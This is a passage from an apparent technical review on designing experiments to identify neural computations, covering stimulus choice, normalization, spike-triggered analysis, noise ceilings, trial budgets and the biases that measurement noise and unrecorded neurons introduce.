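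Simulations suggest that the initial state strongly affects whether a sparse system can be identified. When about a quarter of the variables were active at the start, 27 percent of the simulated cases were fully identifiable. This rose to 52 percent with half of the variables active and 100 percent with all of them active. A second test used ten-variable systems whose visible subspace had between five and ten dimensions. With five, half of the 100 entries of A are undetermined. Without noise, three standard fitting methods recovered the visible part almost exactly, but their estimates of the whole system were wrong whenever part of it was invisible. A fourth method, which used gradient-based training, also made errors in the visible part.

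This analysis assumes that the researcher can read the entire state, so missing units would make the computation harder to identify. It also leaves out process noise, which could help because random fluctuations may push a real brain into states that the stimuli do not reach.

### Inputs that use prior knowledge

Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability*, studied inputs that must work for any initial state. If the researcher knows only that the system is controllable, the input must be persistently exciting of order n + 1. If the researcher knows only that any activity the input cannot affect dies away by itself, no input chosen in advance works for every such system.

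An experimenter can also choose each input after seeing the previous responses. With n latent variables and m inputs, this can shorten the experiment to n + m steps, the fewest that could provide enough equations. For ten latent variables and one input, that is 11 steps instead of 21.

In their 2026 paper, Shakouri and colleagues asked whether more specific prior knowledge permits a simpler input. For systems with one input, rough knowledge of the parameters does not help. Knowing that every coefficient lies in some range, for example, still leaves persistent excitation of order n + 1 necessary. With several inputs, prior knowledge can help. Consider one latent variable and two inputs:

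x(t+1) = α x(t) + β₁ u₁(t) + β₂ u₂(t)

A persistently exciting input of order 2 needs at least five steps here. If the researcher knows that αβ₂ + β₁ is not zero, four steps are enough: no input, then u₂ = 1, then u₁ = 1, then no input. The two steps without input give x(1) = α x(0) and x(4) = α x(3). If x(0) is zero, then x(3) = αβ₂ + β₁, which is not zero, so at least one of these equations determines α. The two middle steps then give β₂ and β₁.

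Shakouri and colleagues also proved that, when there is bounded noise inside the system, a researcher can identify the system exactly only if the candidates are separated by some minimum distance. A short list of fully specified candidates meets this condition. If a model's constants can take any value, however, candidates can be arbitrarily close together, so the researcher can only narrow the range of each constant.

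### Strength

Nonlinear computations add a further requirement, because an input can vary richly over time and still be too weak or too strong to reveal the nonlinearity. Suppose a visual neuron's response to a grating of contrast c, where 0 is uniform grey and 1 is full contrast, is

r = c² / (0.04 + c²)

This is the normalization formula from the introduction with γ = 1, n = 2 and σ = 0.2. These values are illustrative, not measured from a neuron. The alternative model is the same neuron without normalization, r = c²/0.04.

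At c = 0.05, the normalized response is 0.059 and the unnormalized one is 0.0625. These would be hard to tell apart using only faint gratings, and fitting the constant instead of fixing it at 0.04 could remove the difference at that contrast completely. At c = 0.2, the responses are 0.5 and 1.0. The next section considers how many trials are needed to detect such differences. The two rules differ much more at high contrast, but the normalized response is nearly flat there, rising only from 0.94 at c = 0.8 to 0.96 at c = 1.0. Strong gratings can therefore rule out the unnormalized neuron, but they provide little information about the constants of the normalized one.

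The Fisher information from the previous section measures how much a reading at each contrast reveals about σ². The derivative of r with respect to σ² has magnitude 6.25 at c = 0.2, but only 1.38 at c = 0.05 and c = 0.8. Since information grows with the square of the derivative, one reading at 0.2 gives about as much information as 20 readings at either of the other contrasts.

Using only the contrast that is best for estimating σ² would still be a mistake. At c = σ the response is 0.5 for every value of the exponent n, so n can't be estimated from a measurement there. At contrasts above and below σ, the response does depend on n. At c = 0.1 it is 0.2 if n = 2 and 0.11 if n = 3, while at c = 0.4 it is 0.8 if n = 2 and 0.89 if n = 3. The maximum response γ is easiest to measure with strong gratings, where the other constants have little effect on the response. An experiment meant to determine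 all three constants needs contrasts ranging from well below σ to well above it.

Real recordings show the same dependence on input strength. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, measured how the firing rate of ganglion cells in the macaque retina depends on their summed input. In his examples the rate rose ever more steeply with the input, but he notes that the curve often begins to level off with stronger stimuli. A researcher using only the weaker stimuli could conclude that the cells do not saturate. Input strength also affects whether a researcher can recover the message-passing algorithm of Raju and colleagues' simulated brain, as discussed in a later section.

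### Adding a mask

Varying the contrast of a single grating cannot show where the division comes from. The c² in the denominator might be the pooled drive of many neurons, or the neuron might saturate by itself. Both explanations give the same predicted response, c²/(0.04 + c²), at every contrast.

A second stimulus dimension separates them. Suppose the experimenter adds a mask, a second grating that does not drive this neuron but does drive others in the pool, at a contrast of m = 0.4. Under pooled division, the response at c = 0.2 falls to

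0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.17

Under self-saturation, it stays at 0.5. The table gives the predictions at the other contrasts.

| Contrast c | No normalization | Either kind of division, no mask | Pooled division, mask 0.4 | Self-saturation, mask 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

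The mask's contrast has to vary independently of the grating's. If it is always twice the grating's, pooled division predicts c²/(0.04 + 5c²). This equals 0.2c²/(0.008 + c²), which is the formula for a self-saturating neuron with a smaller maximum and a smaller σ. An analyst who fits the constants to such data could not distinguish the two explanations. Changing the contrast of a whole photograph creates this confound because it scales the contrast of every part by the same factor.

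Testing the mask at several grating contrasts also tests whether the mask instead inhibits the neuron by subtracting from its drive. Subtracting 0.032 from the drive of a self-saturating neuron would lower its response at c = 0.2 to 0.17, the same as pooled division. But at c = 0.8, subtraction would leave a response of 0.94, while pooled division gives 0.76. The experimenter should also show the mask alone to check that it does not excite the neuron.

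### Using saturation to measure output weights

Saturation is usually a nuisance, because different states then produce the same response. Annabi, Pomet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Excitation for Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Saturated Outputs*, turn it to advantage. They consider recordings of the form

y = W S(x)

where x is the hidden state, S a known function that saturates and W an unknown table of weights. An electrode that picks up a weighted sum of several neural populations gives recordings like this, with weights that depend on the electrode and on the anatomy.

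Suppose a recording from two populations is y = w₁S(x₁) + w₂S(x₂), where S is 0 when a population is strongly suppressed and 1 when it is strongly driven. A stimulus that strongly drives the first population and suppresses the second gives y = w₁, and the reverse stimulus gives y = w₂. The researcher does not have to know the exact state, because S has the same value throughout the saturated range. If every stimulus strongly drives both populations, the researcher can recover only the sum w₁ + w₂. Recovering the weights of n populations requires n linearly independent patterns of saturation.

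Annabi and colleagues show how to produce these patterns when most of the dynamics are unknown. They assume that the linear part of the system is stable and approximately known, and that the unknown nonlinear part is bounded. A strong enough constant input then outweighs the unknown part and holds the state in the desired range. Two independent input directions are almost always enough, however many populations there are.

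Once W is known, moderate inputs become useful again. If the experimenter can control every population separately and has at least as many independent outputs as populations, feedback can keep the populations out of saturation. The experimenter can then calculate their state from the recording. For Wilson–Cowan networks, a standard model of interacting neural populations, this also yields the connection strengths.

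The proofs allow the input to be as strong as necessary, which living tissue may not tolerate. The method also relies on responses that become exactly constant, but most biological responses level off gradually. In the contrast example, the response at c = 1 is 96 percent of the maximum, so treating it as fully saturated would underestimate γ by 4 percent.

### Stimuli with many dimensions

A stimulus made of a grating and a mask has two dimensions if only their contrasts vary, so an experimenter can test every combination of a few contrasts. Most stimuli have far more dimensions. Chichilnisky gives the example of a display with 256 pixels and three colours, shown to a neuron with a memory of 15 frames, which makes 11,520 dimensions. No experiment can test every combination, so researchers often show random stimuli and infer the computation from the responses.

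The simplest method is the spike-triggered average, the average of all the stimuli that came just before a spike. It assumes a linear–nonlinear model, in which the firing rate is

R(s) = N(w · s)

Here s is the stimulus as a list of numbers, w is the neuron's filter (a list of weights), and N is any function of the weighted sum.

Chichilnisky gives a short proof that the average points in the direction of w. The proof requires a radially symmetric stimulus distribution, meaning that all stimuli of the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared values) are equally likely. Each stimulus s then has an equally likely mirror image s* on the other side of the line through w. Both have the same weighted sum, so they evoke the same firing rate. Adding them cancels the parts perpendicular to w and leaves a multiple of w. This is true of every pair, so the average is a multiple of w,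 whatever the shape of N. Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel has an independent Gaussian value at each moment, has the necessary symmetry.

Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, stated the conditions exactly and proved that without them the method can fail even with unlimited data. The first condition, which concerns the neuron, is that the stimuli before spikes must have a nonzero average along w. The neuron in the contrast example violates this if it responds equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative, because the two then cancel in the average. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.061 between the spike-triggered average and the true filter for a unit of this kind.

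Spike-triggered covariance handles such neurons by comparing variances instead of averages. If a neuron responds to both large positive and large negative values along its filter, the stimuli before its spikes have an unusually large variance in that direction. In the same example, this method recovered the filter with a correlation of 0.989. However, its stimulus requirements are stricter, since Paninski proved that only Gaussian stimuli guarantee the right answer. He and Odelia Schwartz constructed a case with radially symmetric but non-Gaussian stimuli in which the estimate is at a right angle to the true filter.

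The spike-triggered average also requires radially symmetric stimuli, and natural images and sounds generally lack this symmetry, partly because neighbouring values are correlated. Suppose a neuron responds only to pixel 1, and pixel 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The average then gives the pixels weights of 1 and 0.8, so the filter looks wider than it is. *Maximally informative dimensions* reports this broadening for a simulated cell given natural stimuli. If the stimuli are Gaussian, multiplying the average by the inverse of the stimulus correlation matrix restores the weights to 1 and 0.

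Natural stimuli are not Gaussian either, so this correction can fail. Suppose that pixel 1 is −3, 0 or 3 with equal probability, and that pixel 2 has a mean of 1, −2 or 1 respectively, with a standard deviation of 2 around that mean. The two pixels are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the correction changes nothing. If the firing rate rises linearly with pixel 1, with rates of 1, 2 and 3 for example, the spike-triggered average is (1, 0), which is the right direction. If the neuron has a threshold and fires only when pixel 1 is 3, the average is (3, 1). Pixel 2 then seems to have a third of the influence of pixel 1, although it has none. Collecting more data would not correct this error, and would make the analyst more confident in it.

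The same problem affects artificial networks. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the corrected average is equivalent to linear least-squares regression. A researcher who regresses a nonlinear unit's activations on natural inputs can therefore find influences that do not exist.

Other estimators avoid these restrictions on the stimuli by searching for the direction in which the distribution of stimuli before spikes differs most from that of all stimuli. Paninski proved that estimators of this type converge to the correct filter under general conditions. In the simulation with natural stimuli, such an estimator used roughly 50,000 spikes to recover a filter whose match with the true one was about 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. *Retinal adaptation and invariance to changes in higher-order stimulus statistics* (2012) describes an experiment on the salamander retina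 that used the same approach because most of its stimuli were non-Gaussian. The experiment showed each of nine stimulus types for about 29 minutes, more than four hours in total.

### White noise, natural and parametric stimuli

White noise has the best mathematical guarantees, and Chichilnisky also lists practical advantages: it covers a wide range of inputs, avoids adaptation to strong or prolonged stimuli, and suits recordings from many neurons at once. Its main weakness for identifying a nonlinear computation is that it rarely drives a neuron strongly. Suppose the filter of the neuron in the contrast example covers 100 pixels with equal weights. A matching pattern in which every pixel has a contrast of 0.5 gives c = 0.5. Random pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5 mostly cancel, so c has a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the normalized and unnormalized rules almost agree for values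 that small. White noise also makes pooled division hard to detect, because the total drive of a large pool barely changes from frame to frame, and dividing by a constant looks like a lower gain.

Natural stimuli contain the combinations of features that a sensory system normally encounters. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* argues that natural objects can quickly reveal responses to these combinations, and that controlled changes can then test which parts matter. But many of these features occur together, so a response to one can be mistaken for a response to another. Natural images are still valuable for comparing complete models, which a later section covers.

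Parametric stimuli, such as gratings and masks with adjustable contrast, let the experimenter break these correlations and choose contrasts at which the rival computations predict different responses. They can only reveal effects along the dimensions the experimenter varies, so if every grating is grey, the experiment will miss a neuron's dependence on colour.

For the normalization question, using the kinds of stimuli in sequence is more useful than choosing one of them. The experimenter can first use white noise to find the filter, computing the spike-triggered covariance instead of the spike-triggered average if the neuron responds equally to both polarities. The experimenter can then build a grating that matches the filter and a mask that does not, and vary their contrasts independently. If the normalization model fitted to the grating responses predicts the responses to natural images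 poorly, the images probably contain a dimension missing from the gratings that affects the neuron.

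## Budgeting for noise and unrecorded units

Even with well-chosen inputs, real recordings are noisy and incomplete. More trials reduce the uncertainty from noise. But noise and missing neurons can also bias an estimate, and more trials do not correct that bias.

### How measurement noise shortens a memory

Suppose a latent variable follows

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t)

where w is process noise with a variance of 0.19, independent from step to step. The variance of x then settles at 1, because 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 = 1. A disturbance shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, so it takes about 9.5 steps to fall to 37 percent (1/e) of its size.

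The experimenter records y(t) = x(t) + η(t), where η is measurement noise with variance 0.25, also independent from step to step. Regressing each observation on the one before, the obvious way to estimate the memory, gives too low a value. The slope is the covariance of neighbouring observations divided by the variance of a single observation. Measurement noise leaves the covariance at 0.9 but raises the variance to 1.25. This reduces the slope to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72, an effect statisticians call attenuation, and the estimated memory is 3 steps instead of 9.5.

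A longer recording does not help. After 10,000 steps, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.01, so the researcher would reject the true value of 0.9 with great confidence.

Process noise does not cause this error. Without measurement noise, the regression gives 0.9 for any variance of w. Process noise is necessary in a system with no input, because x would otherwise decay to zero and the recording would contain no information about the system's memory.

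The covariances at longer lags solve this problem. The covariance is 0.9 between observations one step apart and 0.81 between observations two steps apart. Measurement noise contributes to neither, so their ratio, 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, is the correct value. Econometricians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The analyst uses y(t−1) to predict the part of y(t) that is not measurement noise, then relates y(t+1) to that prediction alone.

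The ratio is less precise than the regression, and it can fail when the memory is short. If the factor were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the two covariances would be 0.1 and 0.01. Each would have a sampling error of about 0.04 in a recording of 1,000 steps, so their ratio would be almost meaningless.

### Repeats and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually reduce noise by presenting each stimulus several times and averaging the responses. The signal is the average response to a stimulus over infinitely many repeats, and everything else counts as noise, including process noise.

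Suppose a neuron's signal has a variance of 1 across the stimuli and its trial-to-trial noise has a variance of 3. Averaging four repeats reduces the noise variance to 0.75. The signal then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.57 of the variance in the average, a share called the reliability. A model that predicts the signal exactly still can't predict the noise, so its correlation with the averaged responses is the square root of the reliability, 0.76, which is the noise ceiling.

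| Repeats | Noise variance of the average | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The average of four repeats has a correlation of 0.76 with the signal, so a model that correlates at 0.68 with that average correlates at about 0.68/0.76 = 0.9 with the signal. Researchers sometimes use the correlation between two sets of repeats as the ceiling, which is too low. Two averages of four repeats correlate at only 0.57 because both contain noise, while a model's predictions contain none.

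The ceiling depends on the stimuli as well as the neuron. If the experimenter used only faint gratings and the signal variance fell to 0.1, the highest correlation with four repeats would be 0.34. The ceiling applies only to models that predict from the stimulus alone. A model that also receives the simultaneous activity of other neurons can predict some of the trial-to-trial variability and so exceed the ceiling.

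### Estimating signal and noise

The signal variance S and the noise variance N are unknown in practice, but repeats reveal both. Single trials have a variance of S + N, and averages of n repeats have a variance of S + N/n. Solving for the signal gives

S = (n × variance of the averages − variance of single trials) / (n − 1)

In the example this is (4 × 1.75 − 4)/3 = 1. Sahani and Linden (2002), in *How Linear Are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, used repeated responses to measure how much stimulus-related power a model captures. They studied models that treat the response as a linear function of the sound's spectrogram, which is its energy at each frequency over time. In the layers of primary auditory cortex that receive input from the thalamus, these models captured no more than 40 percent of the stimulus-related power. Because the measure excludes noise, the shortfall of at least 60 percent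 is due to the linear models.

Scoring one model against one neuron requires another correction. Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* that the squared correlation r² falls as trial-to-trial variability rises, even for a correct model. Dividing r² by the reliability is meant to correct for this, but it overestimates the fit when there are few stimuli. With m stimuli, an unrelated model has an average r² of 1/(m − 1) by chance, which is 0.11 for ten stimuli. The reliability in the example is 0.4 with two repeats, so dividing by it makes the unrelated model appear to explain 28% of the signal on average.

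Pospisil and Bair found that earlier noise corrections differ widely in accuracy. They recommend reporting each recording's signal-to-noise ratio as a measure of its quality. Up to about 40 percent of some state-of-the-art recordings failed even a lenient criterion for this ratio. Excluding such neurons before comparing models is safer than correcting their scores, because a correction that uses an estimated ceiling near zero can greatly magnify a small error.

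Analyses of many neurons also need the covariance of their signals, and averaging over repeated trials gives a biased estimate of that too. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, simulated ten units, some of which shared noise but no signal. The noise covariance between these units was 1. Averaging five trials reduces it to 0.2, so a researcher who treats the averages as pure signal would estimate a signal covariance of 0.2 when the true value is zero.

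Generative Modeling of Signal and Noise (GSN) estimates the noise covariance from the variation among repeats, then subtracts the part that remains after averaging. The basic version is unbiased but imprecise. A second version shrinks the estimated covariances towards zero, which introduces some bias but is usually more accurate when data are scarce. A simpler method, computing the covariance between separate halves of the trials, performed about as well as the basic version.

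Kay and colleagues also tested GSN on brain scans of a person who saw 10,000 photographs three times each. When they shuffled the responses across photographs and trials, which destroys the signal, GSN's estimate of the signal covariance fell to nearly zero, while simple averaging still produced clear structure. GSN does not improve the estimated response to any single stimulus, so it helps with questions about the population, such as how many dimensions its signals occupy, but not with measuring a tuning curve.

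Subtracting noise in this way works only if the noise is independent from one repeat to the next. Slow drifts in a brain scanner make the noise correlated across repeats. In the example above, a noise correlation of 0.2 would raise the covariance between two repeats to 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, making the estimate of signal variance 60 percent too large. *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments* (*The shuffle estimator*, 2014) addresses this case with an estimator based on the random order of the stimuli. An experimenter who shows all repeats of a stimulus in a row therefore cannot apply it afterwards.

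### Repeats or new stimuli

When recording time is fixed, researchers must choose between repeating stimuli and showing new ones. In Kay and colleagues' simulations, the number of stimuli was the limiting factor for estimating covariance. With 50 stimuli, extra trials stopped improving the estimate of the signal covariance before it became accurate, whereas adding stimuli at five trials each kept bringing the estimate closer to the true value. More trials per stimulus are better, however, for measuring the response to each one.

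New stimuli are usually better than repeats for fitting a model too, because every response constrains the same parameters. A linear filter over 256 pixels has 256 weights. A hundred images provide at most a hundred independent equations, however often the experimenter repeats them, while 400 images shown once can determine all the weights. But without repeats, the experimenter can't estimate the noise ceiling. A reasonable compromise is to fit the model to many stimuli shown once and test it on a smaller set shown many times.

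### Turning noise into trial counts

If two rivals predict responses that differ by Δ and the trial noise has a standard deviation of s, the average of n trials has a standard error of s/√n. The predictions are k standard errors apart when

n = (k s/Δ)²

The previous section compared a normalized neuron, r = c²/(0.04 + c²), with an unnormalized one, r = c²/0.04. Suppose the trial noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At c = 0.05 the predictions differ by only 0.0037, so separating them by two standard errors takes (0.2/0.0037)² trials, or about 3,000. At c = 0.2 they differ by 0.5, so one trial is enough.

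A separation of two standard errors between the predictions is a weak standard, because a researcher who chooses the prediction nearer to the average will be wrong 16 percent of the time. Reducing this to 5 percent requires a separation of 3.29 standard errors.

| Contrast | Difference in prediction | Trials for two standard errors | Trials for 5 percent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0005 | 163,000 | 442,000 |
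| 0.05 | 0.0037 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 16 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At low contrast, the difference shrinks with the fourth power of the contrast c. Halving c can therefore require up to 256 times as many trials, so recording for longer can't realistically make up for a poorly chosen contrast.

The result also depends on the noise model. The variance of a spike count usually grows with its mean, so weak responses are less noisy than the calculation assumes. If the variance were 0.02 times the mean response, it would still be 0.01 at a response of 0.5, but reaching two standard errors at c = 0.05 would take about 360 trials instead of 3,000. A pilot recording with repeats at several contrasts can show how the variance changes with the mean before the main experiment.

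All these counts assume that the experimenter knows the constants. Refitting a constant can remove the difference between two rival models' predictions at a single contrast, so the experimenter should calculate Δ after refitting each model to the other's predictions across the whole stimulus set.

### Noise that neurons share

Recording more neurons in each trial can replace some of the repeats, but less than one might expect. If N neurons have the same signal and a noise variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.1 between the noise of any two, the variance of their average is

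0.1 + 0.9/N

For 100 neurons this is 0.109, about the same as for nine independent neurons. Adding more neurons never brings it below 0.1. More trials still help, because the shared noise takes a new value on each trial.

Some shared noise is harmless. If half the neurons increase their activity with the stimulus and half decrease it, a fluctuation that raises all of them equally cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's activity from the other's. The noise that remains is information-limiting noise, which changes the population's activity in the same way a change in the stimulus would. If noise has the same effect as rotating a grating by one degree, no decoder can distinguish it from a real rotation.

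Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, measure shared noise by dividing the recorded neurons into two halves and decoding the stimulus from each. Noise private to one half affects only that half's estimate, so the covariance of the two estimates for a given stimulus reflects the noise they share. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and each half adds a private error of 10 degrees. The covariance is 25, and its square root is the shared error of 5 degrees. Averaging the two estimates leaves an error of √(25 + 50) = 8.7 degrees, which a researcher could easily mistake for the limit set by shared noise.

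In the head-direction system of mice, which tracks where the animal is facing, the method gave an information-limiting noise of about 8 degrees. In recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in mouse V1, it gave 0.8 degrees for the orientation of a grating. Le and Wei's reviewers at eLife called the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete and asked for more tests of its bias. Part of the 8 degrees may also come from errors in measuring head direction, which could affect both halves alike and inflate the estimate.

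Noise that enters with the stimulus can also cause bias, because it passes through the nonlinearity the experimenter wants to identify. Suppose the effective contrast inside the brain varies around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average response of the normalized neuron rises from 0.0588 to about 0.0605, almost halfway to the 0.0625 that the unnormalized rule predicts without this variation. Three thousand trials would then measure the average accurately without showing which rule produced it. At c = 0.2, the same variation changes the normalized response by less than 0.001, which is another reason to test the rules there.

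### Slow indicators

Many recordings of large neural populations use calcium indicators, molecules that brighten when a neuron fires and then fade slowly, which blurs fast changes in activity. Suppose the activity retains half its value at each step, a memory of about 1.4 steps, while the indicator retains 90 percent of its brightness. If process noise drives the activity and the camera adds no noise, regressing each brightness value on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.966. This implies a memory of 28 steps, which is 20 times too long.

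The lag-two ratio does not correct this, because the distortion carries over from step to step, and the ratio comes out at 0.93 instead of 0.5. Fitting a model with two time constants to the recording gives both 0.5 and 0.9, but a neuron that retains 90 percent of its activity, recorded with an indicator that retains half, would produce exactly the same statistics. The researcher has to measure the indicator's decay separately to know which number belongs to the neuron.

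Measurements can also be too infrequent to capture fast dynamics. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* tried to determine whether context changes the input to a decision circuit or the circuit's recurrent dynamics. It notes that recurrent dynamics faster than the measurements could resolve would look like a change in the input. The speeds in that experiment varied smoothly across subjects, which suggests that the dynamics were slow enough to resolve in most of them.

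### Connections that do not exist

Measurement noise can also make unconnected neurons appear connected. Suppose neuron 1 drives neuron 3 with a weight of 1, and neuron 2 is correlated with neuron 1 but has no connection to neuron 3. With exact recordings of both, a regression of neuron 3's next activity on neurons 1 and 2 assigns them weights of 1 and 0, correctly attributing the correlation between neurons 2 and 3 to neuron 1. The table shows results for less favourable recordings, when neurons 1 and 2 each have a variance of 1.

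| Recording | Correlation of neurons 1 and 2 | Weight from 1 to 3 | Weight from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Both with noise variance 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Both with noise variance 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Neuron 1 missing, neuron 2 exact | 0.9 | – | 0.90 |

Noise makes neuron 1 an imperfect record of the true drive, so neuron 2 supplies some of the missing information. The table shows the weights for unlimited data.

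Das and Fiete, in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, showed that even sophisticated methods with large amounts of data from every neuron in a circuit tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected. The error occurs when the model used for inference differs from the true dynamics, which is inevitable with real brains. Ignoring measurement noise, as in the table, creates one such mismatch.

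Das and Fiete suggest injecting strong noise into the network or pushing it far from its usual state. The table shows one reason this might work. Lowering the correlation between neurons 1 and 2 from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the false connection from 0.30 to 0.05.

Unrecorded common input also makes neurons seem more strongly coupled, and less responsive to the stimulus, than they are. Suppose two unconnected neurons each have the activity

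r = s + h + e

where s is the stimulus, h an unrecorded input that both receive and e each neuron's own noise, all with a variance of 1. Regressing the first neuron on the stimulus and the second neuron gives a coupling of 0.5 and a stimulus weight of 0.5. The true values are 0 and 1. The second neuron's activity is the only available evidence about h, so the regression uses it, and then has to reduce the stimulus weight because that activity also contains s.

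The same pattern appears in real data. In *Resolving Non-identifiability Mitigates Bias in Models of Neural Tuning and Functional Coupling*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues found that common methods often overestimate coupling and underestimate tuning in a variety of recordings. They reduced the bias by first selecting which parameters a model needs and then estimating their values. This order matters for a canonical computation such as normalization, because a fitted influence from neighbouring neurons might only be input they all share.

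### Missing neurons and false mechanisms

Even large recordings capture only a small fraction of the neurons in most cortical circuits. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the consequences on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, a recurrent network that sustains its activity at whatever level the input has brought it to. The other was a feedforward chain, which keeps a memory by passing it through a series of activity patterns, none of which sustains itself.

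A linear model with five latent variables, fitted to recordings of 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit, reproduced the recorded activity very well in both cases but identified both circuits as line attractors. A common score for line attractors is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest, and earlier work took a score above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, which means the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest.

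For example, suppose each input passes along a chain of 20 units, one step at a time, and then disappears, while a final unit sums the activity of all 20. If the inputs are random and independent, neighbouring values of this sum share 19 of their 20 terms, so regressing each value on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.95. A researcher who records only the final unit could conclude that it retains 95 percent of its activity at each step, although it retains none. The ratio of the lag-two to the lag-one autocorrelation is 18/19, or 0.947, which seems to confirm the mistake. A single brief pulse would reveal it, because the final unit's response would stay constant for 20 steps and then stop, whereas the response of a unit that did retain 95 percent would decline gradually to 36 percent over the same period.

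Qian and colleagues proved that the error grows as the chain gets longer relative to the number of recorded neurons. The fitted model's largest eigenvalue approaches 1, the value for a memory that never fades, while every eigenvalue of the chain is 0. A model with few units and fixed time constants cannot reproduce a long chain, so it can only get a long memory by sustaining its activity. When the true network had symmetric connections, partial recording did not exaggerate its time constants, and the fits recovered real line attractors. The error is therefore biased towards attractors, so a line attractor in a model fitted to a small sample of neurons is weak evidence for one in the brain.

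In nonlinear networks, partial recording also produced false oscillations and false stable states. Several other fitting methods made similar errors, and adding hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem. Researchers often make it worse by choosing the fewest latent variables that explain most of the variance, which for these circuits would have been at most two. Qian and colleagues consider directly perturbing the activity the obvious way to validate a supposed attractor.

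Knowing the wiring can help when perturbation is impossible. In the simulated zebrafish from the introduction, one population of neurons, lPT, depends on input from another, ePT. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* reports that an unconstrained model largely missed this input and instead generated the activity through recurrent connections within lPT. A model given the existing connections from ePT to lPT, but not their strengths, recovered their signs and the pattern of their strengths. It also reproduced how activity decays after a disturbance, whereas the unconstrained model produced false oscillations.

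Missing neurons add uncertainty even when the researcher has the right equations. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), latent dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can vary widely around the truth, depending on which neurons are sampled. Removing channels can also destroy identifiability. In the introduction's example of two neurons with activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, either neuron alone leaves x₁ undetermined. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) deals with this problem in recordings from electrodes in the human brain, where analysts exclude the channels being stimulated because their signal saturates. Different latent states may produce the same activity in the remaining channels, so a guarantee proved for the full set no longer applies automatically.

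Recovering the right hidden states would still not establish the mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a neuron fires. It concluded that, for the models it tested, recovering the hidden states does not show that a model has the right dynamics for them.

### Separating recurrent dynamics from input

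Recordings from several brain regions are also hard to interpret because the inputs to each region are usually unobserved. Liu (2025), in *Overcoming non-identifiability issues in brain-wide communication models*, notes that many diagrams of the connections between regions can fit the same data, most of them wrong. The paper's model used additional constraints to recover the correct diagrams in simulations designed to include these problems.

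Trial-to-trial variability offers another way to separate a region's own dynamics from its input. Suppose a region's average activity stays at 1 throughout a trial. The region might retain 90 percent of its activity at each step and receive an input of 0.1, or retain 50 percent and receive an input of 0.5. If process noise raises the activity by 0.2 on one trial, the excess one step later averages 0.18 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

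Galgali, Sahani and Mante, in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, use these deviations, which they call residuals. In the simplest version, activity on a single trial follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u is the input and w process noise. The average over trials of the same condition follows the same equation without w. Subtracting the average from the single trial leaves

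δ(t+1) = a δ(t) + w(t)

The input has cancelled, so the residual δ depends only on the recurrent dynamics and the noise. Measurement noise still biases the estimate of a toward zero, so Galgali and colleagues use an instrumental-variable method related to the lag-two ratio above. In their simulations, ordinary regression consistently underestimated how long activity persists, while the instrumental-variable method recovered the true values.

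They applied it to the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that reported decisions with eye movements. The residual dynamics changed over the course of a trial but remained stable, meaning that deviations always died away. During the eye movements, the average activity rotated through a series of patterns, which other researchers might take as a sign of a recurrent circuit that generates rotations. The residuals did not show a matching rotation, which suggests that input from other areas drives the rotation in the average activity. The analysis needed a lot of data, and one pooled set contained 15,524 trials from 41 recordings.

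The method uses a linear equation, so the residuals have to be small enough for a linear approximation to hold around the average, and that approximation may change over time. The measurement noise has to be independent from one time bin to the next, which is not the case with slow indicators. The method also needs enough process noise, because in simulations with too little, the estimates stayed biased at every bin size.

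The most demanding assumption concerns the input. It cancels completely only if it is the same on every trial of a condition. Variation in the input is harmless if it is independent from step to step, because it then acts like process noise. If the variation itself persists, the estimate mixes the two memories. Suppose the recorded area retains 50 percent of its activity at each step and fluctuations in its input retain 80 percent. Without measurement noise, the regression of each residual on the last gives

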